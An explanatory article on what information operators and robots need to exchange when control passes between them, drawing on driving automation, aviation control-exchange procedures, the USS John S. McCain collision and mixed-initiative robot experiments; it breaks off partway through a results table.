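# Information handover between operator and robot when control changes hands

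## What happens when control passes between an operator and a robot

Many robots work partly on their own and partly under a person's command, and control passes between the two, sometimes several times in one job. Whoever takes over needs information the other has. A person who takes control of a stuck robot has to find out how it got stuck, and a robot that gets control back needs a record of whatever the person changed. The same problem arises for drivers of automated cars, pilots using autopilots, crews on automated ships, staff in power and chemical plants and, more recently, people who work with software agents.

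### Operators, robots and degrees of control

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, plans, and physically acts on them, so an automated car is a robot. Its autonomy is how much it does these things without outside control. The operator is the person who commands, supervises or assists the robot, and may be beside it, in its driving seat or at a screen in another city.

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. After the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, plant workers with only brief training steered military-grade robots this way to inspect the buildings and reactors. They typically worked for many hours in hazmat suits. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin report in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) that the robots had some autonomous abilities, but the people in charge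 did not trust those abilities enough to use them.

In remote assistance, a remote person gives advice or answers a question, and the robot keeps control of its own movements. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the robotaxi company does this. The car sends a specific request, a person responds, and the driving software uses or rejects the response.

Remote advice can come close to remote control. Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that some of its staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, though this had never happened outside training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office based on answers from seven vehicle companies, says Tesla's remote staff can take over and teleoperate a car at up to 10 mph. Markey's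 office also cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. The helper's answer affected what the car did even though the car never gave up control, so remote assistance needs information to be passed as carefully as in a full handover.

In a design with variable autonomy, control can move between operator and robot during a task. Chiou and colleagues used a very simple version in earlier experiments. The operator sat at a laptop with a map, a video picture and a joypad. Clicking on the map sent the robot to that point by itself, the joypad drove it by hand, and the operator could switch between the two at any time. Control can also be divided. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) includes systems in which the person takes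 over only some subsystems, so an operator might drive the tracks and leave the arm to software.

The idea has many names. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers on it and found that 30 defined it, under six different terms. Two common terms are "sliding autonomy" and "adjustable autonomy". Shared control is different because the person and machine act on the same movement at the same time, as when a steering wheel pushes gently back towards the lane while the driver steers.

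### The transfer and the handover

A transfer of control is a change in who commands the robot, or some part of it. The handover is the information that passes at that change, by speech, display, text or data. The outgoing agent gives up or loses control, and the receiving agent gains it. Either agent can be a person or a robot. Transfer and handover often do not coincide. An operator who grabs a joystick takes control instantly without any handover, while a good handover may begin well before the transfer and continue after it.

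Researchers on automated driving use "handover" and "takeover" differently, and not always consistently. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the confusion to 73 of them. Some writers used "handover" for what others called a "takeover", and a few used it only for the change from manual to automated driving. Maggi and colleagues propose using "handover" for one agent giving up control and "take-over" for the other taking it, with the two happening in parallel. Their handover includes anything that eases the change, such as messages, so it covers more than information.

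They also use "receiver" for the agent that gets the *request*, which is easy to misread. When a driver takes the wheel from the automation, the automation is the receiver in their sense, although the driver ends up in control.

### An invented example: the flooded pump room

In an invented example, a tracked robot is closing five valves, in order, in a flooded pump room. After closing valves 1 and 2, it slips at valve 3, cannot free itself, and requests help. An operator takes over by teleoperation, watching through the robot's cameras, and frees it. Since the robot is already there, the operator also closes valves 3 and 4, and notices along the way that a walkway is unsafe. The operator then returns control, and the robot starts on the rest of the job.

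Control changes hands twice here, once in each direction, and both times the receiving agent starts with less than it needs.

### Four ways for control to change hands

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies transfers of control in cars by who starts the change and who has control after it. This gives four cases, which fit other robots just as well.

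| Case | Who starts it | Who has control afterwards | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot asks for help | Robot | Operator | Seconds in a moving car; much longer if the robot can stop and wait |
| The operator intervenes | Operator | Operator | None for the robot; for the operator, whatever time the hazard leaves |
| The operator returns control | Operator | Robot | As much as the operator chooses to give, except in an emergency |
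| The robot takes control itself | Robot | Robot | Often none for the operator |

An agent that takes control on its own initiative is usually ready for it. But when the robot asks for help or the operator returns control, the agent that starts the change is handing control to the other. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent giving up control must then make sure the other can take over, and prepare it to do so.

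How much warning an operator gets with a request for help depends mostly on whether the robot can stop. A car at speed issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to take control, and the driver has a limited time to take over before the system reaches its limits. This time budget has no standard length, but it must cover both the driver's reaction and the manoeuvre. Maggi and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with longer budgets were more aware of their situation, and they caution that a driver who responds fast has not necessarily taken over well.

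Handover is much easier when the robot can wait. Several of the companies that answered Markey's office design their vehicles to reach a safe state, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot communicate with a remote helper in time. The pump-room robot is already stopped, so its operator can spend minutes looking around, provided the water is not rising.

An operator who intervenes has usually noticed something, perhaps a fault that the automation failed to flag. The operator takes control in the middle of whatever the robot was doing, and may not be ready even after choosing the moment. Lu and colleagues mention drivers who take the wheel in a tightly spaced, high-speed platoon, where the automation drives better than they can, or after barely watching the road.

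Returning control is normally the calmest of the four, because the operator can choose when to do it. That probably also makes it the easiest to do carelessly. For example, a driver might switch on the automation in snow that it handles worse than the driver would. Control can also be returned in an emergency, when a driver who has a heart attack or is overwhelmed by information gives up control with no time to explain anything.

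The robot may also take control without the operator's approval, as in automatic emergency braking. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that loses its connection to the operator and has to continue alone. The operator can no longer send anything, so the robot has to rely on what it received before the link failed. If both sides can switch control, they can also end up competing for it. Chiou and colleagues encountered this "conflict for control" between operators and the switching software in their experiment with a physical robot, which is one reason to have firm rules for agreeing on who is in command.

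### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Situation awareness means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and foreseeing what comes next. The three levels come from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* calls her model the most widely adopted. In the pump room, perception is seeing that the tracks are turning but the robot isn't moving. Comprehension is working out that the tracks have lost their grip while the arm still holds the valve. Projection is realising that pulling back hard would wrench the valve. Each level depends on the ones below it. A live camera picture helps mainly with perception, so the operator has to handle comprehension and projection alone.

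People build much of this understanding by controlling the system themselves, and they lose it when something else takes over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The "loop" is the continuous cycle of measuring and adjusting that controls a system. A person in the loop takes part in every decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when necessary, and a person out of the loop leaves the system to run by itself.

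The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why it is hard to take over suddenly from automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator who runs a plant by hand remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings, in a form that will be useful for the next ones. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manually run plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they are due to take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to take over from automation at once has not had that time and can act only on minimum information.

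Asking the person to keep watching does not solve this. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skill fades with disuse. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, until it no longer can. So the person tends to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and after a long time without practice.

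She concluded from this that if the process can run on safely for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within a few seconds, she argued, only a reliable automatic response will do, and if none exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures in between, heavily practised responses can give the operator more time. The same reasoning applies to a takeover request in a car. Whether the warning is long enough depends on how long the person needs to understand the situation.

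Bainbridge argues from experience in process plants and reports no experiment, and her figure of 15 to 30 minutes is not an estimate of what a driver or a robot operator needs. Later experiments support her main point. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 of them, which supported the hypothesis that the more the automation does, the worse people perform when it fails.

How far out of the loop someone is depends on the person as well as the design. Lu and colleagues describe a driver's monitoring on a scale from 0, for someone asleep at the wheel, to 1, for someone fully aware of what is going on. Two people in identical cars, both with the automation steering and controlling the speed, can be at opposite ends of this scale.

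By design, Waymo's remote helpers do not continuously monitor any car, so they know almost nothing about a car's situation before a request for help arrives. By Waymo's figures, about 70 helpers are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 vehicles each. Helpers must therefore get nearly all their information about a car's problem with the request or just after it.

### Common ground

A handover doesn't need to include everything. Two people who have worked a shift together leave most things unsaid because these are part of their common ground, the facts that both know and that each can safely assume the other knows. The second condition is the one that causes problems, because if both sides know a fact but neither is aware that the other does, neither can safely leave it unsaid.

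Reinmund and colleagues, drawing on Chiou's work, note that when either the person or the robot can start a transfer, each needs to understand the other's state, knowledge and capabilities. The robot's understanding is limited to the data its software stores and uses, such as a map, a task list and perhaps an estimate of what the operator has seen. The person and the robot share no knowledge of anything outside that data, even if it seems obvious to the person.

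In the pump-room example, the robot's map still shows the unsafe walkway as a usable route unless the software recognises the damage or the operator marks it. The operator could easily assume that the robot has already registered the danger, because the walkway appeared in a picture from the robot's own camera. Similarly, if nothing updated the task list while the operator was using the robot's arm to close valves 3 and 4, the list still has valve 3 as the next job. The operator, having just closed both valves, has every reason to think that the robot will go to valve 5.

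## Choosing what the receiving agent must be told

A designer can prevent gaps like those in the pump-room robot's map and task list by starting with a general list of what a receiving agent might need, filling it in for transfers from operator to robot and from robot to operator, and then cutting whatever is not worth sending.

### The list of items

A receiving agent must first avoid making things worse. To do that, it needs to know the machine's position, what the machine is holding, what has failed and how much energy is left. It also needs to know about anything nearby that limits what the machine can safely do, such as water, people or a damaged floor.

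To continue the job, the receiving agent needs to know what has been done and what remains, including anything half finished, since a half-closed valve is easy to mistake for a closed one. It also needs to be told the current plan separately, because a list of the remaining valves doesn't show the route or method the outgoing agent had chosen.

Knowing the reason for the transfer lets the receiving agent look in the right place first. A bare fault message helps little. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a robot has to convey the type and severity of an error so that the person can judge how the failure is developing. Similarly, under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which is for people and software agents who share work, an agent that stops for lack of confidence declares a category, such as insufficient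 evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. The category matters because an operator can look for missing evidence, but only somebody with the right authority can lift a limit.

Time left may mean the time until the battery runs out, the water reaches the electronics or a moving car reaches the limits of its automation. It is a forecast, so it is uncertain. A NASA standard quoted by Mavridou and colleagues requires robotic systems to give the operator their present state and a projection of it, for example battery power against the distance still to travel, with an assessment of the projection's uncertainty. The handover should also state how uncertain the other items are, because a reading may be old and a stated cause may be a guess.

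Limits and permissions cover what the receiving agent must not do and what it may do without asking. They are easy to forget because nobody can see them. A camera can show a closed valve, but not the rule that it must stay closed until an engineer has inspected the pipe.

The table fills in the list for both transfers in the pump room, with some further invented details.

| Item | Person taking over at valve 3 | Robot taking control back after valve 4 |
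|---|---|---|
| Machine condition | Tracks turn but don't grip; arm still holds valve 3; battery at 55% | Little to send: the robot's own sensors report its battery, tracks and arm |
| Surroundings | Water 30 cm deep; wall close behind the robot | Map: walkway changed from "usable" to "closed" |
| Work done and outstanding | Valves 1 and 2 closed; 3, 4 and 5 still to do, in that order | Task list: valves 3 and 4 changed to "closed"; only valve 5 left |
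| Current plan | Finish closing valve 3, then go to 4 by the walkway | Go to valve 5 by the longer route, then leave |
| Reason for the transfer | Robot slipped, and two attempts to reverse failed | Robot is free and can do the rest alone |
| Time left | About 50 minutes of battery; no other deadline if the water stays level | Valve 5 must be closed within 20 minutes |
| Uncertainty | Depth reading is ten minutes old; valve 3 may have turned part of the way | Operator saw the walkway from one side only, so other damage is possible |
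| Limits and permissions | Do not pull back while the arm holds the valve | Do not reopen any valve; stop and ask if the tracks slip again |

### Why a robot and a person need different information

Most entries for the person describe a situation, while most entries for the robot change a stored record or set a rule. Jill Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco described this imbalance in *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). In their definition, the person needs to understand the robot's location, activities, status and surroundings, and the robot needs the person's commands and the constraints it must work under.

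The robot's sensors keep working while a person drives it, so its software can afterwards read the battery level and arm position more accurately than the operator could report them. The sensors cannot detect what the operator decided or concluded, such as that a walkway is too weak to cross. By contrast, a person taking over can work out what a slipping track means for a clamped arm, but must first learn that the track is slipping and the arm is clamped.

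The operator and the robot also need information in different forms. An operator can use a vague remark that the floor looked soft near the ladder, but the robot can use it only if its software can record it, for example on a map that can mark areas as "possibly unsafe" as well as usable or closed. A designer who works through the robot's side of the table may therefore find that the software needs new fields.

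Some entries in the handover can stay nearly empty. The operator's reason for returning control, for example, usually doesn't affect what the robot does next. An exception is a driver who gives up control because of a heart attack. The car should then find a safe place to stop and call for help rather than continue the trip.

### What studies of requirements have found

Most studies of information needs have asked what to put on an operator's screen. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of remotely operated vehicles. In one, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five incidents. They complained that they had no all-round view of the truck and could not tell when it was able to take over again. Another, of remote driving, suggested emphasising the reason for the takeover and giving information about the road. In a third,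 researchers collected 80 requirements from 18 interviews, then had people from industry group and rate them, which left 20. The final set included a 360-degree view, the vehicle's position, its faults and the traffic rules.

These lists do not separate what an operator needs at the transfer from what the operator needs ten minutes later. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) covers each stage separately. Wolf and Diermeyer gathered 57 kinds of display element, such as speed and oil temperature, from more than 60 existing interfaces. Nine experts, each with at least a year's teleoperation experience, rated every element as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at five stages: automated driving, the change to the operator, teleoperation, the change back, and automated driving again. Five experts rated the elements for remote driving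 and four for remote assistance.

For the moment when control passes to the operator, both groups rated the camera picture at the maximum of 2.00, and the vehicle's speed and the display of who has control at 1.75 or higher. The remote assistance group saw no use for mileage or oil temperature at any stage. On average, the remote driving group rated elements 0.22 higher than the remote assistance group, which fits the idea that a person who steers needs more detail than a person who advises.

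Some facts matter mainly at the transfer. For remote driving, the experts rated information on which seats are occupied at 0.40 while the car drives itself, 1.60 at the change to the operator, and 1.00 once the operator is driving. They rated an explanation from the automation at 0.60, 1.40 and 0.60 in the same three phases. An operator apparently needs such facts once, to get oriented, and can then do without them on the screen.

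The remote assistance group rated explanations at only 0.50 throughout, so Wolf and Diermeyer left them out of the display they built from these ratings. Remote helpers may still need a reason, because the experts rated only what should stay on screen permanently, and a reason can be given once, with the request. A helper who gets a specific question from a Waymo car, for instance, already has much of the reason.

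Each group had four or five experts, so one person's background could change an average rating considerably. Wolf and Diermeyer assigned the experts at random but suspect that more of those from passenger transport ended up in the remote driving group. That could explain why this group rated sound from the cabin at 2.00 during teleoperation, while the other group rated it at 0.75.

They then tested a remote assistance display on 36 people, mostly young men, who guided a car about 50 metres by clicking on a series of photographs. One version showed 29 elements all the time. The other showed fewer while the car drove itself. The reduced version scored better on a standard usability questionnaire, 76.6 against 68.5 out of 100, and the average time to finish fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds. But everyone used the full version first, then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one, so practice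 may explain the improvement. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the versions.

The participants also rated the individual elements, but a simple test may underrate information that is necessary on the road. They gave latency, the delay on the connection, 1.00 where the experts had given it 1.50, and the camera inside the car 0.56 where the experts had given it 1.25. The test used photographs, which had no delay and showed no passengers. Colley and colleagues left overview maps out of their simulator because its scenario did not refer to anywhere else, although they considered maps relevant in real use. Wolf and Diermeyer's experts rated the map 1.75 for remote assistance.

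The experts rated only information for the person, so none of this covers what the vehicle needs from the operator. They did describe the return of control, in which the car checks its own confidence before it resumes driving.

The wider literature has the same gap. Mavridou and colleagues extracted 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into six categories and 21 subcategories. They discussed the result with five specialists, then tried it on another 448 requirements from 19 different sources, and 412 fitted an existing subcategory.

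In the first collection, 56 requirements were about sharing information to keep the team aware of the situation. Of these, 51 concerned information from the robot, such as its status, its recorded data or a change of mode, and only five concerned information the robot gets from or about the person. In the second collection, 14 of 70 concerned information from or about the person. One example requires that users be able to enter and change informal priorities, which would not cover two valves closed by hand. The specialists independently remarked on how little the requirements covered what a robot should know about its human teammate.

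Requirements for failure and restart were also scarce. Of the 448 requirements in the second collection, one covered recovering from a failure and three covered starting the system, although the first collection had 11 and four. These counts measure only what people have written down, and one well-written requirement can cover as much as ten others. The sources are also all in English, and many are from aerospace. Even so, a designer who only adopts existing requirements will probably brief the person adequately but tell the robot very little.

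### What SBAR and PRAWNS convey

Fields with long experience of shift changes use fixed handover formats. Clark, Stanton and Revell (2019) reviewed handovers between people in high-risk work and identified 19 techniques. The most common was standardisation, usually through a checklist or a mnemonic. About two-thirds of the review's 83 sources discussed standardisation, according to Clark (2020), a doctoral thesis that includes the review.

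Hospitals often use SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. For the pump room, an SBAR report might be: "The robot is stuck at valve 3. It had closed valves 1 and 2 when its tracks lost their grip. The arm is now anchoring it to the valve, and reversing would probably bend the stem. Release the arm before driving." The last two parts are an interpretation of what the facts mean and what to do about them.

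British air traffic controllers who handle approaching aircraft use the mnemonic PRAWNS at handover. The letters stand for barometric pressure, the runway in use, the area's sectors and how they are organised, the weather, non-standard priority information, and the strips that record each aircraft's status. Nearly all of these are discrete facts, and the incoming controller has to work out what they imply. A pump-room equivalent would be "arm closed on valve 3, tracks slipping, water 30 cm".

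Clark attributes the difference to the work itself. A doctor cannot take in a patient's condition at a glance, whereas controllers need much the same facts at every handover and can pass them on in a predictable form. Incoming controllers also watch the radar before and after they take over. PRAWNS can be short because the incoming controller is trained to interpret it and has already seen the traffic.

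When a stuck robot calls a remote operator, the operator is closer to the doctor's position and will usually need an interpretation. The robot should also send the observations behind it, because its diagnosis may be wrong and an operator who hears only "the tracks have lost grip" may not check whether something has jammed them. Something like PRAWNS is better suited to information for a robot, whose software can store "valve 3: closed" directly but may not be able to use an opinion.

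Fixed formats have drawbacks. Clark points out that hospitals apply SBAR in very different circumstances, and that a general checklist may not suit a particular role or task. Some of the reviewed work warns that rigid checklists encourage one-way transmission, with the receiver asking too few questions, and that a badly designed checklist makes the handover longer and adds irrelevant content. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites reductions in medical errors after hospitals introduced such formats. It adds that researchers have mostly judged the formats by those later errors, and seldom by what the reports contained. This makes it hard to tell which items helped.

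A shift handoff under the newer *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol* includes task summaries, current status, the next action, blockers and active policy constraints. This covers most of the list above, but it has no named fields for time left or uncertainty. Whoever fills in the handoff has to remember to add them, for example by noting under status that a figure is ten minutes old.

### Deciding which facts are worth sending

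A list of items can still produce dozens of facts, and someone must choose among them. In *Using Bayesian belief networks to improve distributed situation awareness in shift changeovers*, Rosário, Amaral and colleagues (2022) used probabilities to make this choice. They interviewed the operators at a polymer-injection plant that ran three shifts with one operator on each. They then sorted the answers by the three levels of situation awareness and used them to build a Bayesian belief network.

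Such a network joins variables with arrows and gives each variable a set of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When one value becomes known, the probabilities of the others change. In an invented network for the pump room, learning that the water is rising might raise the chance of losing the robot from 2% to 40%. Learning that a camera is running warm might raise it only to 3%, so the handover should report the rising water first.

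Bishop and colleagues take Rosário's work as evidence that a principled ranking is possible, but they object that somebody has to specify a limited set of variables by hand, which makes the method less suited to open-ended work. This objection is strong for a rescue robot but weaker for a plant that has the same valves every day. The probabilities also came from the operators' own views of what was critical, so if all of them underrated a variable, the network would underrate it too. Rosário and colleagues call the network's performance excellent because it represents those views, which is a much easier test than whether the next shift made fewer mistakes.

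A ranking by influence also leaves out how easily the receiver could find each fact alone. Bishop and colleagues note that this varies greatly, since some facts are in plain view while finding a misplaced item may require a physical search. They also cite a study in which junior doctors preparing a handover relied on memory more often when information took longer to check, and made more errors as a result. So the facts that are hardest for the receiver to recover may also be the most likely to be passed on incorrectly.

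A simple rule takes account of this. Let *p* be the chance that a fact will matter before the receiver finds it out, *L* the harm from not knowing it when it matters, and *c* the burden of sending and reading it. The fact is worth sending if *p × L* is greater than *c*. Here is the rule applied to three facts for the operator who takes over at valve 3, with invented numbers and with *L* and *c* in minutes of lost work.

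| Fact | *p* | *L* | *p × L* | *c* | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm still holds the valve | 0.3 | 120 | 36 | 0.1 | Yes |
| The room is flooded | 0.0005 | 60 | 0.03 | 0.1 | No |
| Valve 1 took 40 seconds to close | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | No |

The flood is serious, but the operator will see it in the first camera picture, so a sentence about it would waste time. If the camera were broken, *p* would be far higher and the sentence would be worth including.

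Rough estimates are often good enough. For the arm, the fact is worth sending as long as *p* is above 0.1 ÷ 120, or about 1 in 1,200. It would still be worth sending even if the guess of 0.3 were 300 times too high.

Reading a message takes a receiving robot almost no effort, so nearly all of *c* is the operator's effort in entering it. If closing off a walkway on the map takes six clicks, operators will be tempted to skip it. A designer can get more of these facts sent by cutting the work to one click, or by having the software record valve movements automatically during teleoperation.

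Bishop and colleagues compared two kinds of automatically written report on 13 half-finished rounds of a hospital-like computer game. Reports that focused on outstanding needs and left out completed actions had more estimated value for their length than exhaustive ones. In the pump room, however, leaving out completed actions would send the robot back to valve 3. A report can safely omit them only when the receiving agent's own records already show them.

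The rule works badly for rare facts with catastrophic consequences. In the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, workers at a shift change did not tell the next shift that a condensate pump was missing its safety valve. When the next shift had trouble with another pump, they restarted the one without the valve, and explosions followed. Clark cites analyses that blame the disaster partly on this omission. Someone on the outgoing shift could have thought it very unlikely that anyone would need that pump. If *L* is equivalent to ten million minutes, a *p* of one in a million gives 10 and the fact is included, but a *p* of one in a billion gives 0.01 and it is left out. Nobody can tell such probabilities apart by feel at the end of a shift, and counting deaths in minutes of lost work is also dubious.

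For this reason, every handover should include a short list of facts, whatever the calculated odds that they will matter. Good candidates are disabled safeguards, forbidden actions and people in the danger area. Clark reports that control rooms in the energy industry go further, favouring long, detailed checklists because a single missing detail can be disastrous. Operators have time for these when the plant is running steadily, but a driver with a few seconds' warning does not.

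Often *p* is unknown, because it depends on what the receiver already knows. Bishop and colleagues argue against modelling that knowledge at all, since the report may have to be written before anyone knows who will read it. Their argument applies to a pool of remote helpers, where it is sensible to assume the reader has seen nothing. It applies less when the receiver is a robot, because the robot's designer can check which records the software holds and work out in advance what they will lack.

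The rule also treats each fact separately, although every added fact makes the others harder to find. Thirty facts that each pass the test can make it hard to find the one about the arm. A driver who has eight seconds to take over would spend half of that time reading a four-second message, so *c* is very large and perhaps only one fact will pass.

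## Agreeing who has control, and telling the agent that loses it

The operator and robot have to agree on who controls what, and the agent that loses control needs information of its own. A good briefing for the receiving agent is wasted if the outgoing agent acts as though it were still in control, or if each thinks the other is in control.

### What the outgoing agent needs to know

Above all, the outgoing agent needs to know that it has lost control. If the pump-room robot's software keeps sending commands to the tracks after the operator takes over, those commands will conflict with the operator's joystick inputs. An operator who hasn't noticed that the robot is driving again may push the joystick, get no response and conclude that something has broken. The outgoing agent also needs to know which functions it has lost, because it may have kept others.

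The reason for the change affects what the outgoing agent should do next. If the operator takes over driving because the robot's route is unsafe, the software should discard that route. If the operator only wants a closer look at a crack in the wall, the route is still good and the software can save it for later.

An agent that loses control usually still has work to do. While the operator drives, the software can monitor the battery and the water level, and an operator who has returned control may have to watch for things the sensors can't detect. If nobody decides who monitors the water level, each side may leave it to the other.

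Finally, the agent that loses control should know when it may get control back. An operator who expects the robot to ask for help at valve 5 in about ten minutes can do other work until then, but should stay available to take over.

### Splitting control between functions

Suppose the robot is driving itself to valve 5 and the operator wants to turn its camera to inspect the damaged walkway. The operator takes over only the camera, but this also affects the driving.

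| Function | Who commands it now | What the other side must know |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks | Robot | The operator's joystick will not move the robot |
| Camera | Operator (previously the robot) | The robot may lose its view ahead and must slow down or stop |
| Arm | Robot | The operator should not expect to move it |
| Emergency stop | Both | Either side can use it without asking |

If the software uses the same camera to detect obstacles, the robot can no longer detect what is in its path as it drives once an operator turns the camera towards the walkway. The software therefore has to register that it has lost control of the camera, even though it still controls the tracks.

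The right to change who has control belongs on the same list as a separate item. In the mixed-initiative system of Chiou and colleagues, both the operator and the software could drive the robot, and both could decide who drove. Chiou and colleagues also tested a version in which only the software could decide. The operator still drove by joystick when the software allowed it, but could neither take control nor refuse it.

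### Offer, acceptance and confirmation

Pilots have a standard way to transfer control. *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommended it after numerous accidents in which pilots, particularly students and instructors, had misunderstood who was flying. An instructor who wants the student to fly says "You have the flight controls." The student answers "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats "You have the flight controls." The circular also recommends looking to check that the other person has the controls.

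An FAA handbook replaced the circular in 1999. The US Navy's *Assuming Control of the Aircraft*, a training text, teaches a similar three-way exchange that either pilot may start. Pilots must say "controls" and never "it", which can be misunderstood. In an example from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, air traffic control warns of another aircraft ahead, the instructor says "I've got it", meaning that the other aircraft is in sight, and the student lets go of the controls.

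Under the FAA procedure, a student who is giving up control keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls." The outgoing pilot therefore stays responsible until the receiving pilot accepts, even if no answer comes. With the final confirmation, the outgoing pilot shows that they have heard and are letting go. If it doesn't come, the receiving pilot should keep flying and ask, since the outgoing pilot may still be holding the controls.

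In an emergency there may be no time for an offer. The circular tells instructors to take the controls and calmly announce "I have the flight controls." It warns that anxious students can be very strong, and that fighting them for control during a recovery gains nothing.

Two pilots side by side can hear and see each other, but messages between an operator and a distant robot can arrive late or get lost. Suppose the operator offers control of the tracks back to the robot, the connection drops, and the operator drives somewhere else before the robot's acceptance arrives. The robot has then accepted control based on a situation that no longer exists. An offer should therefore expire after a set time, and the system should reject any later acceptance.

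A lost acceptance is worse, because the robot may start driving while the operator still feels responsible. Extra confirmations can't remove the doubt, since whoever sends the last message can't know that it arrived. A better design keeps a single record, normally on the robot, of who commands each function, and makes the robot obey only the agent named there. A lost message can then leave the operator misinformed for a while, but it can't put two agents in command of the tracks at once.

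If a robot asks the operator to take over because it can't cope, and the operator doesn't respond, leaving the robot in control is a poor solution. The robot needs a safe stop to fall back on.

### The collision of USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48. According to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the probable cause was the US Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. One contributing factor was a steering mode that let one station gain control unintentionally, without any action at the other.

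*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that sailors could steer the McCain from five stations. On the morning of the collision, the helmsman was handling both steering and speed. The captain saw him struggling and ordered him to keep the steering but hand the speed control, or thrust, to a second sailor at the neighbouring station, called the lee helm. During the change, a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well, according to the NTSB findings that PassageMaker reprints.

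Neither man realised this. The helmsman tried the wheel, got no response and called out a loss of steering. The lee helmsman expected to control only thrust and didn't know that he could now steer the ship.

Both men's screens showed which station had control. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, describe a small box with green text slightly larger than 12-point type. The captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders centred while the ship swung left. The ship was turning largely because its two propellers were running at different speeds.

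The crew formed more wrong beliefs as they responded to the emergency. In *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule summarises evidence from the full NTSB report that the helmsman did not press the emergency steering button because he wrongly thought it would send control to the steering station at the stern, and that the officer of the deck skipped that step because she wrongly believed the system was already in its backup manual mode. By the Singapore bureau's timeline, the stern station had the steering about a minute before impact, the helmsman took it back some 15 seconds later, and the stern station then took it again.

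In its normal, computer-assisted mode, the navigation system guarded against accidental transfers by requiring sailors at both stations to press buttons before steering moved. Backup manual mode removed this requirement so that sailors elsewhere could take over at once if, say, an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain had ordered backup mode about 45 minutes before the thrust transfer because he distrusted the automated functions, which had produced many alarms, most of them false. Avoiding those functions also meant losing the confirmation step. Soule reports that crews commonly used backup mode on this ship and similar ones.

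Only thrust, not steering, was supposed to change hands on this bridge, so the word "controls" would not have been enough. The sailors would have needed to say something like "You have thrust, I keep steering". A later US Navy lesson, Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, traces the uncontrolled turn to confusion about "who had control of what". According to Soule's summary, the ship's operating procedures also did not explain how to shift steering from one bridge station to another.

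### When software takes control from the operator

On the *McCain*, the helmsman received no prominent warning that he had lost control of the steering. Chiou and colleagues alerted their operators in three ways whenever the software changed who was driving: an aircraft engine-failure alarm, an announcement of the new mode in synthetic speech, and a displayed notice. None of these alerts included a reason for the change.

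The software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an idealised route planner would recommend. It smoothed the shortfall over time, so that a brief pause would not trigger a switch:

smoothed error = 0.06 × newest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

Chiou and colleagues replayed operators' runs from an earlier experiment to find the settings that best matched when the operators had switched control. This gave an error threshold of 0.07 metres per second. The largest possible error was 0.1, so if the robot suddenly stopped, the error would pass the threshold after about 20 readings. The software then switched control from the operator to the robot, or from the robot to the operator. It did not switch while the robot was reversing, on the assumption that whoever was driving was getting it out of trouble.

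The first experiment used a simulated robot in a maze-like arena. Sixteen people took it from one end to the other and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser sensor. In another, the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which distracted them from driving. Runs averaged 374 seconds when both the operator and the software could switch control, and 392 seconds when only the software could. The same people had averaged 418 seconds when only they could switch, but that was seven months earlier, so practice may account for some of the improvement. They also rated the workload lower when the software could switch. One participant said that a completely neglected robot would "at least" do something meaningful.

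The second experiment was a harder test of the software. Twelve people remotely steered a real robot through offices and a corridor, looking for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. Each person tried all three arrangements, in varying order.

| Arrangement | Average time | Changes of control per run |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 366 s | None |
| Only the operator can switch | 328 s | 9.1 |
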